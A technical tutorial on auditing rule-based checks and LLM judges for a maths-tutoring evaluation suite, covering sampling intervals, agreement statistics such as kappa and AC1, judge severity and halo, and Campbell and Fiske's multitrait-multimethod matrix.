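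A check can pass a tenth of the bad explanations even when only 1% of its passes are wrong. Suppose it passes 900 explanations and fails 100. An auditor reads all 100 failures and a random 100 of the passes, and finds 20 wrong failures and one wrong pass. One wrong pass in 100 suggests about nine in 900. About 89 explanations are then bad (80 true failures and nine wrong passes), so the false-pass rate is 9/89, or about 10%. About 911 are good, so the false-fail rate is 20/911, or about 2%.

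These estimates need confidence intervals. One wrong pass in 100 gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 5.4%, using Wilson's method, which works well for rare errors. Among the 900 passes, that means between 2 and 49 are wrong, so the false-pass rate could be from about 2% to 38%. The auditor would need to read more passes to narrow this range.

If the audit finds no errors in *n* random cases, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Finding no errors therefore puts the rate below about 1% with 300 cases and below about 6% with 50.

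The rule applies only to the kind of case that the auditor sampled, and it assumes that the auditor would have noticed any errors. Vasileva had a judge re-examine 300 verdicts from the early version, and the judge agreed with all of them. Since about a tenth of the reported failures in that version had discrepancies, either the sample left those failures out or the judge missed the discrepancies.

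A pooled sample also gives little information about any single check. Three hundred verdicts spread evenly over 30 checks is only ten per check, and finding no errors in ten cases shows only that a check's error rate is below 26%, with 95% confidence. It's better to audit the most important checks individually. The audit is worth repeating when a new model formats its output differently.

### Testing whether a check measures the right thing

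A check that works as its author intended may still lack validity. The tutoring suite uses code to check for the word "pair" and a judge to check for the idea that the two leftover ones make a pair. It would be cheaper to drop the judged criterion and let the word stand in for the idea. To find out whether that would work, a teacher could read 100 explanations, without seeing the program's verdicts, and mark whether each one expresses the idea. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

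| | Expresses the idea | Doesn't express it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "pair" | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Doesn't contain "pair" | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The program and the teacher agree on 60 of the 100 explanations, but a program that passed every explanation would agree with the teacher just as often. Comparing the rows is more informative. The idea appears in 64% of explanations with the word and 50% of those without it. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about −7 to 35 percentage points, so these results don't show that the word and the idea are related.

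If the evaluator used the word to measure the idea anyway, the false-pass rate would be 25/40, or 62.5%, and the false-fail rate would be 15/60, or 25%.

The relationship may be weak because the prompt tells the model to use the word. A model can comply by putting "pair" anywhere, and training on the check would probably weaken the relationship further. In explanations written without that instruction, the word might be a better sign of the idea. The check is still a valid measure of whether the model used the required term.

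If the 150-word limit is meant to keep explanations readable, the evaluator can test it in a similar way. Teachers would rate how easy each explanation is to follow, and the evaluator would compare the average ratings for different lengths, such as under 50 words, 50 to 100, 101 to 150 and over 150. A single correlation between length and rating could be misleading, because if very short explanations are cryptic and very long ones are tiring, it could be close to zero even though length matters a lot.

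Longer explanations may also come from harder prompts. In a fairer test, someone would cut explanations of more than 150 words to fit the limit, and different teachers would rate the two versions. If the shorter versions are no easier to follow, the limit may still be useful for a phone screen, but nobody should report it as a measure of readability.

### Scoring length

A program can turn a word count into a score in several ways. Here are three for the tutoring suite:

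- **Pass or fail:** the score is 1 up to 150 words and 0 above that.
- **Graded:** the score is 1 up to 150 words, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 200.
- **Target range:** the score is 1 from 80 to 150 words, and falls in a straight line to 0 at 40 words on one side and 200 on the other.

| Words | Pass or fail | Graded | Target range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
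| 148 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 155 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pass-or-fail score is right for a real limit, such as a text box that cuts off everything after the 150th word. But it treats 155 words and 300 words as equally bad, so it can't show that a new version of the model is much closer to the limit. A graded score can show this, but it's easy to mistake for a pass rate. Vasileva gives a 48-word response about 0.96 when the target is exactly 50 words, although the response fails the requirement. When the requirement was never to repeat a word, the average graded score was 78.6%, but only 28.4% of responses passed.

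Purpura and colleagues compute graded scores and then count any score of 0.5 or higher as a pass. With the graded score above, this would effectively raise the limit from 150 words to 175. Their keyword score is the share of required keywords found, so the buttons answer would pass if it contained "odd" and "even" but not "pair".

A target range makes sense when a response can be too short as well as too long. Purpura and colleagues use one for readability, where a text loses credit if it's easier to read than the target. But their score for varied sentence length goes up with the standard deviation, so adding one rambling 60-word sentence to a text of short ones can raise the score. In the tutoring suite, the 80-word minimum is a guess until teachers' ratings show that shorter explanations are worse. The program should therefore save the word count itself, so the evaluator can change the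 range later without generating the responses again.

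## Writing the judged criteria and testing the judge against people

The tutoring suite leaves three criteria to a judge: a reason that covers any two odd numbers, definitions in terms a beginner knows, and a closing question that makes the student use the explanation. Unlike the right verdict on a word limit, the right verdict on these criteria isn't known until people have read the explanations, so the evaluator tests the judge by comparing its verdicts with theirs. The comparison works only if the judge and the people are answering the same question, which depends on how the evaluator writes the criteria.

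### One criterion per call

The best argument for scoring each criterion in a separate call, instead of the whole rubric at once, is the halo effect, in which one overall impression influences the scores on every criterion.

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of judges that scored student essays, tested this with six inexpensive judges and five criteria per essay. It measured halo as the correlation that remained between a judge's scores on different criteria after adjusting statistically for the essay's quality and the judge's severity. With separate calls, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed less halo.

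Separate calls do less for accuracy, at least on short texts. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built a benchmark of 2,458 cases, each with a model's output, one yes-or-no criterion and a human label. On research reports of about 7,000 tokens, putting several criteria into one call made little difference. On records of coding agents' work averaging 49,000 tokens, every judge they tried got worse once a call held four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. A 150-word explanation is much easier to search than either a report or an agent record.

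Separate calls add less cost than their number suggests. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three judges both ways. Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much for two of the judges and 1.2 times as much for the third.

A criterion given to the judge separately must be clear without the rest of the rubric. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) requires each criterion to be unambiguous, to test a single requirement, and to need no outside reference or other criterion to interpret it. For example, "The closing question tests the reason given above" breaks the last rule if "above" means another line of the rubric.

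### Yes or no, or a scale

The evidence people usually cite for yes-or-no criteria comes from *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of long research reports with 2,593 criteria written by experts. Sharma and colleagues compared three judges with nine expert annotators on 303 reports, using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. The judges scored between 0.53 and 0.57 with three levels (satisfied, partially satisfied, not satisfied) and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart.

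But they produced the two-level verdicts by merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied". Merging can only remove disagreements, and it can produce a gap of this size without any improvement in the judge. Here is an invented set of 100 verdicts:

| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: satisfied | 38 | 9 | 3 | 50 |
| People: partially | 9 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
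| People: not | 4 | 6 | 20 | 30 |

Macro F1 is 0.56. Merging the last two levels raises it to 0.75 without any change in the judge's verdicts.

Part of the gap arises because chance scores are higher with fewer labels. *Rating Roulette* (2025) points out that two scorers who guess evenly among the labels will agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Similarly, a judge that guesses at random, but uses each verdict as often as people do, gets a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three. That difference of 0.17 is nearly as large as the reported gap of about 0.19.

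How much of the difference between two and three levels remains depends on how one corrects for chance. By simple subtraction, the judges score about 0.24 above chance with two levels and 0.22 with three, which is almost the same. As a share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, they cover 48% with two levels and about a third with three. Any remaining difference probably comes from the middle level, which is hard for everyone; in the invented table, F1 for "partially" is only 0.25. An evaluator would have to ask judges yes-or-no questions and compare the results to find out whether they do better that way.

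Yes-or-no scoring still has advantages for narrow criteria, because people can label faster and dispute the verdicts more easily. A scale is worth the extra work when each level describes something visible in the text. "Explains neither word, one word or both" would work for the criterion about "odd" and "even", though two yes-or-no criteria would record the same information.

Without such descriptions, judges and people can use a scale differently. In one set of learner essays that Rao and Callison-Burch used, 36% of the human scores were at levels 4 and 5 of a five-level scale, but none of the three language-model judges put more than 4.2% of its scores there.

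### Definitions and examples

The judge and the teachers should read the same text, and it should settle the cases that people are likely to argue about. For the first judged criterion it might be:

> The explanation gives a reason why the sum is even, and the reason holds for any two odd numbers. It can be in everyday words, without algebra. Examples alone do not count, however many there are.
>
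> Pass: "Each number leaves one button over, and the two leftovers make another row."
>
> Fail: "3 plus 5 is 8, and 7 plus 9 is 16."
>
> Fail: "Two odds always cancel out."

The last example is included because it sounds like a reason. Examples like these are often called anchors because they fix what a verdict means.

Peng and colleagues examined the mistakes of several strong judges and found two common kinds. Judges treated a criterion as fully met when the evidence was only partial, and they added requirements that the criterion didn't contain, such as specific wording. The second and third sentences of the criterion above guard against both mistakes.

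Adding short examples to the criteria slightly raised macro F1 on two-level verdicts in Sharma and colleagues' tests, by 0.01 to 0.03. When they had a language model expand the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples, macro F1 fell by about 0.2. A model's longer rewrite of a rubric therefore needs testing before use, even if it looks more careful.

The same change to a rubric or prompt can improve one judge and make another worse. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, gave two judges an essay rubric with added context, three sample essays and separate calls. They measured agreement with human scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two scorers put every pair of essays in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. With separate calls alone, GPT-4o's tau on the five criteria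 of one essay task ranged from 0.36 to 0.50. With the context and sample essays added, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.55. Llama 3.1 70B's tau didn't rise, and it fell significantly on three criteria. Both models are old, but Peng and colleagues also found opposite effects with newer ones. Telling judges to require that criteria be explicitly and completely satisfied raised one judge's accuracy on coding records by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2.

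### Getting human labels

To test the judge, the evaluator needs a sample of explanations that people have labelled. A random sample usually contains too few failures to measure the judge's catch rate well. If the sample has only four failures and the judge catches two, its true catch rate could be from 15% to 85% (Wilson's 95% interval). With 50 failures and 25 caught, the range is 37% to 63%.

So the sample should include many failures. The evaluator can take explanations from a weaker model, or from prompts on which the tutoring model struggles. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models ask for missing information in scientific tasks, validated its judges on 80 cases balanced across four outcomes, including several kinds of failure. Choosing cases by the judge's verdict also works, but the evaluator has to reweight the counts to correct for that selection, as with the audit of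 a rule-based check. Deliberately spoiled explanations are easy to make, but their faults may be more obvious than real ones.

At least two people should label every explanation without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's labels. For the criterion "terms a beginner knows", the labelers should be people who teach beginners. The next step is to compare their labels with each other, one criterion at a time. If they often disagree on a criterion, it needs rewriting, and the cases they disagree on are good material for new examples. Peng and colleagues had two groups label everything independently. The groups agreed on 90.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.81, and the team then rechecked the evidence to settle the rest. The work took about 500 person-hours, or 12 minutes per case, though a tutoring explanation should take far less.

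It makes sense to compare the judge with the people only after that, and both must be measured against the same kind of target. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), judges' scores on one criterion correlated at 0.42 with those of individual people, and people's scores correlated at 0.47 with each other. The judges' correlation rose to 0.52 against the average of three people, because averaging removes noise. Comparing that 0.52 with the 0.47 would lead to the wrong conclusion that the judges outperformed the people.

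The results should also be reported for each criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on seven criteria for chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. The average kappa with the human consensus was 0.66, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

If the judge does badly on one criterion, the evaluator can rewrite it, try another judge, or leave that criterion to teachers. A rewritten criterion needs to be tested on a fresh labelled sample, because the old sample guided the rewriting.

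### Four ways to measure agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of responses on which two scorers give the same verdict.

Cohen's kappa corrects that share for chance. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

For a yes-or-no criterion, *C* is the chance that both scorers would pass a response plus the chance that both would fail it, if each gave verdicts at random at their own pass rate.

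Weighted kappa is for scales, where a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Each pair of scores gets a penalty, usually the squared distance between the two levels divided by the largest possible squared distance. On a scale from 1 to 5, a difference of one level costs 1/16 and a difference of four costs 1. Then

weighted kappa = 1 − *D* / *E*

where *D* is the average penalty in the data and *E* is the average penalty expected by chance.

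Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For a yes-or-no criterion, with *q* as the average of the two scorers' pass rates,

AC1 = (*A* − *G*) / (1 − *G*), where *G* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

With *k* categories, *G* is the sum of *q*(1 − *q*) over the categories, divided by *k* − 1. As failures get rarer, kappa's chance term approaches 1 and AC1's approaches 0.

Suppose the teachers and the judge have each scored 100 randomly chosen explanations on whether the reason covers every case:

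| | Teachers: pass | Teachers: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 94 | 2 | 96 |
| Judge: fail | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

They agree on 96%. For kappa, *C* is 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.9232, so kappa is 0.0368 / 0.0768, or about 0.48. For AC1, *G* is 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0768, so AC1 is 0.8832 / 0.9232, or about 0.96.

High agreement doesn't always come with a low kappa. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a judge with people on 664 criteria and found lower agreement, 89.3%, but a kappa of 0.76. These figures imply chance agreement of about 55%, so passes and failures must have been fairly balanced.

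### Is a low kappa only an artefact?

Many papers treat the first pattern, usually called the prevalence paradox, as a defect of kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out because its validation sets are skewed, and reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK instead. For two categories, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it adds no information beyond raw agreement. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) prefers AC1 on the grounds that kappa looks misleadingly low when a label is rare.

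In the worked table, though, the teachers failed four explanations and the judge caught two of them. Half of the real failures got through. To see which statistic reflects this, compare the judge with one that passes everything, and then with itself on a sample that is half failures:

| | Judge in the table, 4 failures in 100 | Judge that passes everything, 4 failures in 100 | Judge in the table, 50 failures in 100 |
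|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures caught | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Agreement | 96% | 96% | 74% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

If the judge keeps the same error rates, as the last column assumes, it catches 25 of the 50 failures and wrongly fails one of the 50 good explanations.

On the skewed sample, kappa can distinguish this judge from one that passes everything, but AC1 can't. Kappa is still 0.48 when the skew is removed, so the skew doesn't explain the low value. The judge is poor at finding failures, which the 96% figure didn't show.

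The paradox does occur with other judges. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of good explanations has a kappa of 0.85 on a balanced sample. If only 20 of 1,000 explanations are bad, its kappa drops to 0.40 with the same error rates. Even then, the lower kappa reflects a real difference, because the judge now fails 67 explanations and 49 of those are good. A teacher who opened the failed ones would mostly be wasting time, though someone who only wanted to know whether bad explanations slip through might be satisfied.

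Skew is an even weaker excuse when kappa is near or below zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, found that one judge had a kappa of 0.85 with people for file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two other measures. After also inspecting the judges' reasoning, it attributes the low values mostly to the prevalence paradox. But in a yes-or-no table, kappa is negative only if the judge flags a smaller share of the real violations than of the harmless cases. If a person flags one case in 100 and the judge flags a different one, they agree on 98% of cases and kappa is −0.01. A sample with so few violations is weak evidence against the judge and no evidence in its favor.

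*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends reporting both raw and chance-corrected agreement. Reporting the four counts in the table is better still, because readers can use them to calculate every statistic here, as well as the two error rates that matter most, a false-pass rate of 2/4 and a false-fail rate of 2/96.

### Severity and halo

A judge can rank explanations much as people do and still score them all too low, a tendency that researchers who study human examiners call severity. Suppose teachers give scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often, and the judge always scores one level lower. The correlation is 1 and weighted kappa is a fairly high 0.71, although the judge and the teachers never give the same score.

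*LLM Judges as Raters* measured how lenient or severe 12 judges were on 977 Brazilian practice essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. The study fixed its hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Yet all 12 judges' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would not have noticed the difference in severity.

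The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, which makes the zero point uncertain but doesn't affect the spread among judges. On four sets of English essays that two trained people had scored, the people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Part of that contrast comes from comparing the range across 11 judges with the gap between two people. By standard deviation, a fairer measure, the judges varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people.

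A judge's severity matters most when a score has to reach a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, the most severe of the inexpensive judges failed 56% of all the Brazilian essays despite their passing human scores. The study then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate the judge's average offset from the human scores, and subtracted that offset from the judge's scores. Wrong failures fell to 10% of essays, but 16% now passed wrongly, because subtracting a constant can't correct disagreements about particular essays.

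A judge can also become harsher or more lenient when its version changes. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the scores by 133 points on average. It's worth keeping a small labelled set and rescoring it after each version change. In this study, 20 essays would usually have been enough to reveal four of the five changes.

With yes-or-no criteria, a severe judge makes more false failures than false passes, and a lenient judge makes more false passes. The judge in the worked table made two of each, so it is neither severe nor lenient, but it is not very good at finding failures.

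The same study's result on halo is a warning about comparisons. It had planned to compare judges' halo on the Brazilian essays with trained people's halo on two of the English sets. On that comparison the judges averaged 0.26 and the people 0.15, just enough to meet the criterion that the study had set for judges showing more halo. But the two groups had scored different essays on different criteria. When the judges scored the English essays on the same criteria as the people, the result reversed:

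| | Judges (median) | Two trained people |
|---|---|---|
| First English set | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second English set | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more affected person in either set. The people's figures had also changed, from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, because the statistical model now included the judges. Halo figures from different studies are therefore not comparable. The study treats the question as unresolved, partly because the second comparison was run only after the first results were known. The finding that separate calls reduce halo is better supported, since it compares the same judges on the same essays.

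### Scores that bunch in the middle

Some judges give almost everything the same score. *Instructional Agents* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to generate materials for five university courses, which instructors and language models then rated from 1 to 5. The models' overall scores mostly fell between 2.9 and 3.1, while the instructors' scores were spread much more widely.

The paper's standard deviations differ widely between the models (about 0.03 to 0.3) and the instructors (0.75 to 1.4), but they may not be comparable, because the instructors' figures probably include differences between individual people while the models' describe averages over courses. The averages for different materials are more informative. For GPT-4o's materials, the instructors rated the learning objectives highest, at 4.24, and the syllabus lowest, at 2.74. GPT-4o rated its own learning objectives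 lowest, at 2.63, and none of its six averages was above 3.28.

Stretching the judge's scores over a wider range would help only if they were in the right order, and here they weren't. Mukherjee and colleagues saw something similar when they trained three judges on human labels for medical answers. Training widened the spread of the judges' scores from about a third of the human spread to slightly more than the human spread, but their correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

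These raters were models from 2024, and newer ones may spread their scores better, which is quick to check. If the judge gives 90% of the explanations a 3, the scale isn't measuring much, even if the average agreement is high.

### Judges that agree with each other

When several judges from different companies give the same verdict, it is tempting to skip the human labels. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether that is safe, using 1,182 answers to everyday questions in Indian languages. Three people and five judges scored each answer:

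| Criterion | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The figures are average correlations. On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but their agreement with people reached only 58% and 66% of that level, so their scores reflected a shared standard that differed from people's. Agreement with people was much closer on task quality, at 88%, because that criterion depended on verifiable requirements.

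Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern on seven sets of graded criteria in English. On every set, four automatic judges (three language models and a classifier) agreed more with one another than with the human labels. They note that noisy labels or a shared level of strictness among the judges could also produce this pattern. Still, no panel vote was clearly more accurate than the best single judge.

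A clearer rubric can make judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, identified the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most and had a language model rewrite them. On a set of news summaries, the judges' agreement rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic for several scorers. Rewriting the same number of other clauses had almost no effect on agreement, so it mattered which clauses were rewritten. But the judges' agreement with expert ratings did not clearly change (−0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement changed clearly. Presumably the judges converged on the rewriting model's interpretation, which need not match the experts'.

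Consensus is probably more useful for criteria with a checkable answer. Peng and colleagues found that the mistakes of three leading judges overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. If judges mostly make different mistakes, a second judge can catch some of the first one's. For the tutoring suite, disagreement between two judges would also be an easy way to choose explanations for the teachers to read. Agreement would not justify leaving the rest unread, because both judges may have made the same mistake.

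### Reliability coefficients from test theory

People who design exams have a century of statistics for reliability, and some of them need no human labels. One is KR-20, which measures how consistently a set of yes-or-no items ranks the people taking a test. For *k* items,

KR-20 = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − *S* / *V*)

where *V* is the variance of the total scores and *S* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the items, with *p* as the share of people who pass each one. Cronbach's alpha extends it to graded items. With responses in place of people and criteria in place of items, anyone can calculate it from a judge's verdicts.

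KR-20 is a poor measure of a judge's accuracy. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built short science answers from known pieces, so that the correct verdict on each of ten criteria was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 180 of these answers and got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a value of 0.52 here did not indicate a mediocre judge, since a perfect judge would have had almost the same value.

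KR-20 depends heavily on how much the responses differ. If all the tutoring explanations are about equally good, their total scores hardly vary and the coefficient is close to zero, even if the judge is accurate. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a fixed error rate produced values from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on the mix of answers. The near-match between 0.522 and 0.523 was partly luck, because this judge's errors came in clusters that raised the coefficient.

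KR-20 measures whether a rubric's criteria rank responses consistently, but an evaluator needs correct labels to find out how often the judge is right and in which direction it errs. Stable verdicts, like those of Shergadwala's judges, can't replace those labels either. Zhu's judge was lenient, accepting 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejecting 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so an evaluator can identify which lines to rewrite.

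### How accurate judges are by type of criterion

The benchmark by Peng and colleagues, from June 2026, gives a recent picture of accuracy on single criteria. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of real passes that the judge passes and the share of real failures that it fails. A judge that passes everything gets 50%. The judge in the worked table, with 98% and 50%, gets 74%. These are the results for three of the strongest judges:

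| Type of criterion | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports: format | 95.6 | 95.1 | 93.6 |
| Research reports: dates and numbers | 93.8 | 93.3 | 91.9 |
| Research reports: reasoning and conditions | 95.7 | 86.4 | 91.2 |
| Research reports: factual evidence | 93.8 | 91.0 | 90.3 |
| Coding records: requested outcome | 84.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| Coding records: planning and progress | 83.7 | 92.6 | 82.7 |
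| Coding records: use of tools | 90.3 | 89.7 | 81.8 |
| Coding records: system and project rules | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

Measured against the final labels, individual people averaged 94.5 on the reports and 90.5 on the coding records, so the best judges were about as accurate as a person. All three companies have since released stronger models.

An overall score can hide important differences between judges. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 score 91.4 and 91.7 overall, but they are nearly five points apart on reasoning. Of the tutoring criteria, "gives a reason that covers any two odd numbers" is the closest to reasoning, so an evaluator choosing between the two judges should compare their reasoning scores first.

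The benchmark is less informative about the other two criteria. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or unverifiable, including any that called for a subjective preference. They might well have removed "in terms a beginner knows". Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest that judges do much worse on criteria like that, and the teachers' labels are the only way to find out how much worse.

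## Checking the two kinds of measure against each other

Unit tests check the tutoring suite's code, and teachers' labels check its judge. Comparing the code's scores with the judge's on the same explanations is a further check that takes little extra work, because both sets of scores already exist. Interpreting the result is harder, because a correlation of 0.4 between a program and a judge can be a good or bad sign, depending on what each is supposed to measure.

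### Which agreement to expect

Code and a judge should nearly always agree when they score the same criterion. An evaluator can therefore test the judge on a criterion that tested code already scores, such as "contains the word 'pair'". Suppose the two disagree on 14 of 200 explanations, and in 12 of those the judge accepted "twos" in place of "pair". This judge applies criteria loosely, and the evaluator needs to know that before using it on criteria that code cannot check. Agreement on all 200 would show only that the judge can detect a word.

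A moderate correlation is normal when code and a judge score related qualities. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) had five small models answer 11,528 questions from a Reddit forum and compared the answers with the replies people had posted there. One rule-based measure was cosine similarity, for which a fixed program turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Three judges also rated how well a sample of the answers reflected people's replies, and these ratings correlated with cosine similarity at 0.42 at most. That seems reasonable because both measures concern overlap with the replies but define it differently.

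If a rule-based metric and a judge-scored rubric are meant to measure separate qualities, such as length and instructional quality, a high correlation between their scores is a warning that the judge may be rewarding length. The better explanations in the sample may also happen to be longer.

A low correlation is sometimes unavoidable. If 4% of explanations fail a keyword check and 40% fail a judged criterion, the correlation between the two verdicts can't exceed 0.25, even if every explanation that fails the check also fails the judged criterion. Random variation in the judge's scores also lowers the limit. If the judge's repeated scores correlate with each other at 0.81, their expected correlation with any other measure is at most 0.90, the square root of 0.81.

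### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists had the same problem with personality and ability tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every test score reflects both the trait the test is meant to measure and the method it uses. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

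They also defined reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between very different ones. Code and a judge score text in very different ways, so agreement between them is stronger evidence of validity than agreement between two judges.

Here is an invented matrix for 100 explanations of why the sum of two odd numbers is even. The code measures brevity by counting words (fewer is better), terms by the share of required words present, and reasons by counting "because", "any" and "always". The judge rates the same three qualities from 1 to 5.

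| | Code: brevity | Code: terms | Code: reason | Judge: brevity | Judge: terms | Judge: reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: brevity | (1.00) | | | | | |
| Code: terms | −0.10 | (1.00) | | | | |
| Code: reason | −0.20 | 0.25 | (1.00) | | | |
| Judge: brevity | **0.60** | 0.00 | −0.05 | (0.85) | | |
| Judge: terms | −0.05 | **0.55** | 0.15 | 0.35 | (0.85) | |
| Judge: reason | −0.15 | 0.20 | **0.20** | 0.35 | 0.45 | (0.80) |

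The values in parentheses show how well each measure agrees with itself when repeated. The bold values compare code and judge on the same quality. Campbell and Fiske set four conditions for a matrix like this:

1. The bold values should be clearly above zero. Brevity and terms meet this condition. With 100 explanations, the 0.20 for reasons has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.38, so it barely does.
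2. Each bold value should be higher than the correlations between code and judge on different qualities, in the same row and column. Reasons fail, because the judge's rating of the reason correlates just as well with the code's count of required terms.
3. Each bold value should also be higher than the correlations between different qualities scored by the same method. Brevity and terms pass again. Reasons fail badly, since 0.20 is well below the 0.45 between the judge's ratings of terms and reasons.
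4. The qualities should be related in the same pattern throughout. They are, since terms and reasons are the most closely related pair in every part of the matrix.

The evaluator should therefore stop using the count of "because", "any" and "always" as a measure of reasons. The matrix also has evidence of a problem with the judge. Its ratings of different qualities correlate at 0.35 to 0.45, but the correlations are only −0.15 to 0.20 when the code scores one quality and the judge scores the other. Campbell and Fiske call this difference method variance, and in a judge it is probably the halo effect. They cite ratings of teachers from 1920 in which intelligence correlated at 0.63 with voice quality. The judge's lower reliability can't explain the difference, because random variation would lower its correlations.

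A measure can also fail because it correlates too strongly with something it isn't meant to measure. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of "social intelligence". Three of its parts correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with the matching parts of a general mental ability test at 0.31 to 0.48. These correlations did not show that social intelligence was a separate ability. A score for "instructional quality" would have the same problem if it correlated more strongly with word count than with teachers' ratings.

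Few evaluators can fill the whole matrix with code and judge scores, because code can't measure a reason or a useful question well. Teachers' ratings can replace the code scores for those criteria.

### How the level of analysis changes the answer

All 100 explanations in the matrix answered one prompt. With several prompts, the correlation can change completely. Suppose a judge gives these scores from 1 to 10 to three answers to each of three prompts:

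| Prompt | Words | Judged scores |
|---|---|---|
| What is an even number? | 40, 50, 60 | 3, 4, 2 |
| Why is the sum of two odd numbers even? | 80, 90, 100 | 5, 6, 4 |
| Why do we flip a fraction to divide by it? | 120, 130, 140 | 7, 8, 6 |

Within each prompt, length and score correlate at −0.50, and the longest answer gets the lowest score. Over all nine answers the correlation is 0.81, which could be mistaken for a strong preference for long answers. It is positive because the prompts that need longer answers also get higher scores. Harder topics may give the judge more reasoning to credit.

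The within-prompt correlation for a whole suite is the correlation between word counts and scores after subtracting each prompt's average word count and average score. It is the right figure for choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt. For ranking models, the right figure is the correlation between each model's average word count and average score over the same prompts. The pooled correlation mixes differences between prompts, between models and between individual answers, so it is hard to interpret by itself.

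Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, compared a judge's scores with people's ratings, both for whole models and for individual interpretations. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all of the interpretations, and trained people rated 60. Across the five models, the judge's coherence score had a correlation of 0.67 with people's overall ratings, the highest of the judge's five scores. But 59 of the 60 interpretations that people rated had received the same coherence score, so the score could barely distinguish one interpretation from another. The ranking of models also depended on tiny differences, since four of the five had average coherence scores between 4.994 and 5 on a five-point scale.

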